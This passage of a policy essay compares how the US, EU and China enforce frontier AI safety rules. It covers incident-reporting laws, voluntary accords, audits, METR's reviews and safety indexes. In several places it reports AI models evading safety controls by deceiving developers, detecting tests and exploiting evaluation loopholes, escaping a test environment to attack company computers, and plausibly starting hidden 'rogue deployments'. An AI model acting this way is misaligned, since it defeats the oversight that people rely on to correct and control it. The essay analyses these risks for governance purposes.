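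California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet its law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This follows from the law's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A case where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU's code would require a report on a serious cyberattack even if nobody was hurt.

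An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, was broader. It would have required reports within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047. SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

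Late amendments also narrowed the protection for employees who report dangers, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's main protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a disabled safeguard while working on something else may have to rely on general employment law. This seriously weakens the law as a way to detect hidden hazards.

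The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue, and no lawsuit by the state is publicly known. The closest thing to a case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

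*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. The law's supporters never intended it to work mainly through fines. Companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks what they say. The report concedes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors also show how small the pool of experts is. One now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the state office that receives the incident reports.

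### New York, Illinois and the fight with Washington

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The bill the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, and all three states chose transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

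The industry and the White House have tried to stop states from making such rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look at withholding some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

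A single hierarchy would not have had this fight, but it would not have had the state laws either.

### What Washington asks of the companies

The US government has tested frontier models since 2024 through a centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it examine their models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot fine a company or block a release. The administration removed the centre's head in April 2026, and the centre has reportedly paused its publications.

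In June 2026 the U.S. president issued an executive order on classified testing of AI models. Classified tests can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that no public laboratory should have. But reporters and outside researchers cannot see the results, so they cannot tell whether the tests were thorough or whether anyone acted on a bad result.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating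 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

In December the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A dated promise is easier to check than the commitments that 17 Chinese firms made in 2024, because reporters can ask on 1 January who the auditors are.

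The usefulness of the audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and under the accord the companies hire them. In a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in 2013 that auditors hired by the factories often reported false readings just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. China's environment ministry took a similar precaution with its air monitors in 2016.

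The table sets out the main rules and agreements. No penalty under any of them is publicly known.

| Rule or agreement | Status | Who checks | Time to report a serious incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
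| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Emergency services office and attorney general | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | New office in the financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | CAISI | No legal deadline | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies | No legal deadline | None |

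### Critics with access but no authority

Some of the most detailed public checks on a frontier developer so far have come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

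METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. These led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

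No comparable outside review of a Chinese developer is publicly known. METR published its criticism, so regulators in California and Brussels, or journalists, can use it. But METR depends on companies for access and cannot order Anthropic to improve its monitoring. A developer that expects a bad review can refuse to take part, unless a law like the AI Act requires it to admit evaluators.

### When the government punishes a company for its limits

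The US government's harshest known action against a frontier developer arose from a dispute over military use, not a safety failure. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security threat.

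Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is in tension with safety rules, because a developer needs some control over its models to correct dangerous behaviour or block misuse.

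Anthropic's case shows that a pluralist government can also pressure a company for setting safety limits. But American judges ruled on the merits, and one court sided with the company against the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling against it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

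## What does this imply for frontier AI safety requirements?

A frontier AI safety rule might require every developer to test, before release, whether its model can carry out serious cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government within days and delay releasing any model that crosses a set danger threshold until its safeguards are good enough. Enforcing this rule would depend on the same steps as enforcing a cooling-system requirement at a pesticide factory, from writing the rule to applying it again the next year. Only some of the lessons from mines, milk and aircraft carry over to AI.

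### Writing the rule

China could write the rule quickly by extending the safety test that public chatbots must already pass before launch. Its standards committee has considered the subject before. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the committee told developers, in a February 2024 version of the standard, to watch for models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The final version names none of these dangers. Air pollution rules had a similar problem before 2012, when the leadership had a policy but cared more about growth.

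The European Union has written most of this rule. In the United States only a few states have come close, and California lets each company choose its own thresholds. Lobbying explains part of the difference. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticised OpenAI for opposing California's law and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. The earlier finding about pluralist states therefore holds for AI. Industry can delay or weaken a rule, but industry's opponents can put the subject on the agenda without the leadership's permission.

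### Who can test a model, and who can stop it?

To detect dangerous models, a government needs people who know how to test them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the United States and China both have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can evaluate frontier models are not the officials with the power to act on the findings.

In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise but no power to block a release. The White House removed its head, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after only four days in the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, also has expertise. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help spread nuclear weapons. The executive order of June 2026 invites companies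 to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly for classified hacking tests. The White House cyber office, the National Security Agency and the Treasury all want a role, but none of them clearly decides when a model is too dangerous to release.

China's internet regulator, the CAC, can keep a chatbot off the market, but it specialises in controlling information. The industry ministry, the planning agency, the police and the security services each cover part of the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but they cannot stop a release.

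This gap does not always prevent action. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. According to Asia Society, the order barred foreign nationals from using the model because officials feared that adversaries could get around its safeguards. So the US government can stop a model when it wants to, but it did so here under an export law, which sets no safety threshold that a company could plan for.

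Regulators in other industries have also lacked technical staff. The engineers who understood Boeing's aircraft worked for Boeing, and China's drug regulator once had fewer than twenty people to check tens of thousands of licences. Europe's AI Office comes closest to combining legal power with technical staff. Europe and the United States are both pluralist, so the difference between them suggests that regime type does not decide which governments combine the two.

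### Can officials trust a test score?

AI companies mostly run their own tests, so a danger threshold creates the same temptation as China's death ceilings. Suppose a model really is above the threshold for hacking skill, but results vary from one round of testing to the next, and any single round has a 30 percent chance of putting it below. A company that tests once and reports the result will wrongly pass 30 percent of the time. If it tests five times and reports only the lowest score, its chance of passing is

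1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent.

The company would not have to falsify anything. It could also test a model with weak prompts or without the software tools an attacker would use.

Fisman and Wang needed many yearly totals to expose the manipulation of death counts. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so there would be too few scores to run the same check. The thresholds in the US government's classified hacking tests are harder to game because companies don't know exactly what they are.

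Models can also distort their own evaluation results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. At the Upper Big Branch mine, someone had to warn the miners of an inspection, but a model may detect a test without anyone's help.

Publishing test results would let outsiders look for these problems, but few Chinese developers do so. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. Many of the 857 were presumably too weak to be dangerous, so the low number is better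 evidence of how little the companies disclose than of how risky their models are.

Outside testers can do better. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk claims, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. A rule that applies only before public release would miss this danger. Reviewers for the Index noted that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after the company's staff were widely using the model.

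The closest Chinese example is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and had no veto over the findings. A fixed fee removes one of the pressures that corrupted the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But DeepSeek still chose the tester and can choose a different one next time.

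Even an honest test only predicts harm, and a catastrophe is too rare to confirm the prediction. Miners die every year, so a government can at least see whether the number is falling. Suppose strict enforcement cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

- 0.98^10 ≈ 82 percent with weak enforcement, and
- 0.99^10 ≈ 90 percent with strict enforcement.

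Ten years without a serious accident would therefore give a government almost no evidence of whether its rule worked. Near misses, such as when models broke into real computers in the summer of 2026, are more common and more informative, if companies report them.

### Why would a company report a danger or delay a release?

Unlike a mine owner, an AI company may gain by announcing that its product is dangerous, because a model that hacks well is a powerful model, and customers and investors want powerful models. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax announced that its new model, M4, had broken modern encryption schemes in testing and had shown that it could escape a closed test environment and attack the company's own computers. MiniMax said that it had restricted some of these abilities in the public version and would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according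 to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the state-run *Global Times*.

Hidden mine accidents are therefore a poor comparison for dangerous abilities, which companies sometimes advertise, but a better one for failures that embarrass a company, such as a safeguard that staff switched off or a model that deceived its developers. A Chinese company would normally report such a failure to officials who want it to succeed, both in Zhejiang and in the poorer province of Anhui, whose champion is the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The European code at least makes honest reporting less risky, because it states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

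Delaying a release is harder still, because a company that waits alone loses customers to its rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem by itself. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some companies had made their promises depend on what competitors do. Listed companies also answer to shareholders, and Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed in Hong Kong.

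A binding rule would remove the disadvantage among companies in the same country, but not between China and the United States. Leaders in both countries treat AI as a contest with the other, which gives them a reason to excuse their own leading companies from the rule. The earlier evidence suggests this danger is greater in a centralized state, where a project the leadership sponsors has no powerful critics. Sponsorship does not rule out restraint, though, since Beijing stopped approving new nuclear reactors within days of the Fukushima accident.

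Central command worked best when it reacted quickly, as it did in the pandemic. Speed helps less with open-weight models, because an enforcement campaign can delete an app but not a file on a foreign computer. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, sees a benefit in open models lagging behind closed ones, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. A rule that delayed the release of open weights would give them more time, but it would have to work on the first attempt because the government couldn't delete copies already downloaded abroad.

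### Could the Communist Party enforce an AI treaty?

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year ban on developing the most powerful AI. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce it. They could shut down training, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

An essay that tests the proposal against China's political economy argues that such a regulator could not exist there. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute. It did so under pressure from above, after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. The essay also predicts that local governments would protect a successful AI company by adjusting its safety assessments and delaying inspections, and warns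 that China's leaders may abandon a treaty once the country no longer needs foreign chips.

The essay proposes giving up on independence and aiming for competence, transparency and oversight, as in China's nuclear industry. It also suggests that the Party committees in many Chinese technology firms and research institutes could pass on safety orders and report breaches. It cites research linking more Party involvement to greater transparency in food regulation and less corruption in companies. It adds that a strong national mandate might avoid a conflict like the one at OpenAI, where people who put safety first lost influence. The essay expresses uncertainty about how far a treaty could draw on these ideas.

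There is a strong case that Party committees would help pass orders down to companies, which have complied with Beijing's content bans when the leadership made its wishes plain. The case that they would help pass bad news up is much weaker, because the committees belong to the same hierarchy as the officials who don't want to hear it. Party secretaries were in charge of Sanlu's home city and of Wuhan when officials there kept quiet. The research on food regulation shows only a correlation between Party involvement and transparency, and the Party may have become more involved in places that were already improving.

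Party committees also do not address the essay's greatest concern, that the leadership might break a treaty in secret, because the committees would help it do so. Only foreign inspectors, satellites, or employees willing to talk could reveal the breach. The nuclear comparison supports this, since China's nuclear regulator had foreign partners and reviewers as well as inspectors who did not work for the provinces. Beijing could create similar inspectors for AI on its own, but foreign scrutiny would require an agreement.

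To help reach a treaty, the essay suggests offering equipment, training and common test methods, since negotiators cannot write that they distrust another country's local officials. This would also give outsiders a better view of the testing. The essay concedes that the United States and its companies may currently be the larger obstacle to a treaty. The dismissal of CAISI's head shows that American testers also face political pressure.

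### Safety policies inside China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose a route that needs no treaty or new regulator. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

Zhang and colleagues propose including "frontier safety policies" in the prevention and monitoring phases. In these policies, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, at what level it will act, and which safeguards it will then add. The CAC would register a model only if the company had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a suite of tests that regulators could adopt.

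The proposal's big advantage is that it uses a check that companies already have to pass. Voluntary promises have achieved much less. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twenty had signed by the end of 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by then, and some companies elsewhere had also broken the promise.

China can also react quickly to a new kind of AI product. When an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the national cyber emergency centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. However, they were mostly protecting the state's own data, and restricting an agent for that purpose is easier than telling a leading company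 to hold back its best model.

The proposed register would still miss models that a company uses internally or releases only as open weights, which is where the danger may be greatest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may underreport when they audit themselves. They also compare tests for dangerous abilities to the network that warns of earthquakes, but seismographs, unlike self-audits, are not run by anyone who profits from a low reading. Beijing learned from its air monitors that people with a stake in the results should not control the measurements. For AI, the remedy would be to pay for the tests centrally and forbid testers to sell other services to the companies they test.

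China's emergency system has also failed to pass on warnings, as in Wuhan. For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, in which staff can admit mistakes without punishment. These would probably do more for honest reporting than any new test, but they would also be the hardest part to adopt in a system that dismisses officials after every major accident.

### What the grades measure

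The Index is the most detailed public comparison of AI companies' safety practices. In its summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table compares them with the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025.

| Company | Country | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
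|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
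| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice the gap between those averages. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules on frontier models.

Chinese companies do relatively well on safety practices that Chinese law requires. In December 2025 the reviewers praised some of these practices, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents, and said they gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. In the summer edition, Z.ai and Alibaba scored C- for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. But all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the institute found no binding national rules on frontier risks. This pattern fits the idea that Chinese companies do what the state checks and little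 more.

The Index mostly grades what companies disclose, so it cannot confirm that idea. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its survey. Some indicators reward practices common in the West, such as publishing voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies may follow draft laws and official standards instead. The institute calls a fair comparison of the two countries "challenging".

Changes in the scores over time do not isolate the effect of enforcement either. China's chatbot standard took effect only a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence for the first edition, and all three Chinese scores fell in the second, but the panel and two of the indicators had also changed. Evidence for the summer edition ended on 3 June 2026, two months before the EU could fine anyone, so Mistral's score does not measure the effect of the AI Office's new powers.

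### What the risk monitor measures

Concordia AI's risk monitor tests the models themselves, so it depends less on what companies choose to publish. It scores models from leading developers around the world on hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its index accounts for both a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards hold.

The monitor's first report, covering models up to the third quarter of 2025, found large differences between companies in the same country. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low risk scores, while xAI's scores for loss of control rose sharply. The scores of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early in the year and then fell for hacking, biological and chemical risks.

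The results for 2026 are less reassuring. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stopped improving. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitor in July, so some of the increase may come from new tests.

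These scores do not measure whether enforcement made any model safer. A risk score can rise because a model became more capable, even if the company obeyed every rule. China's chatbot tests did not cover these dangers by name, so the early fall in Chinese scores probably came more from the companies' own choices than from the tests. The state does demand stronger content filters, which might have helped lower the scores by also blocking dangerous questions.

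A better test would follow the same companies before and after a rule becomes enforceable, and compare them with companies outside its reach. The EU's new powers make this possible. If models sold in Europe improve faster on independently run tests after August 2026 than similar models sold elsewhere, enforcement would be a plausible reason.
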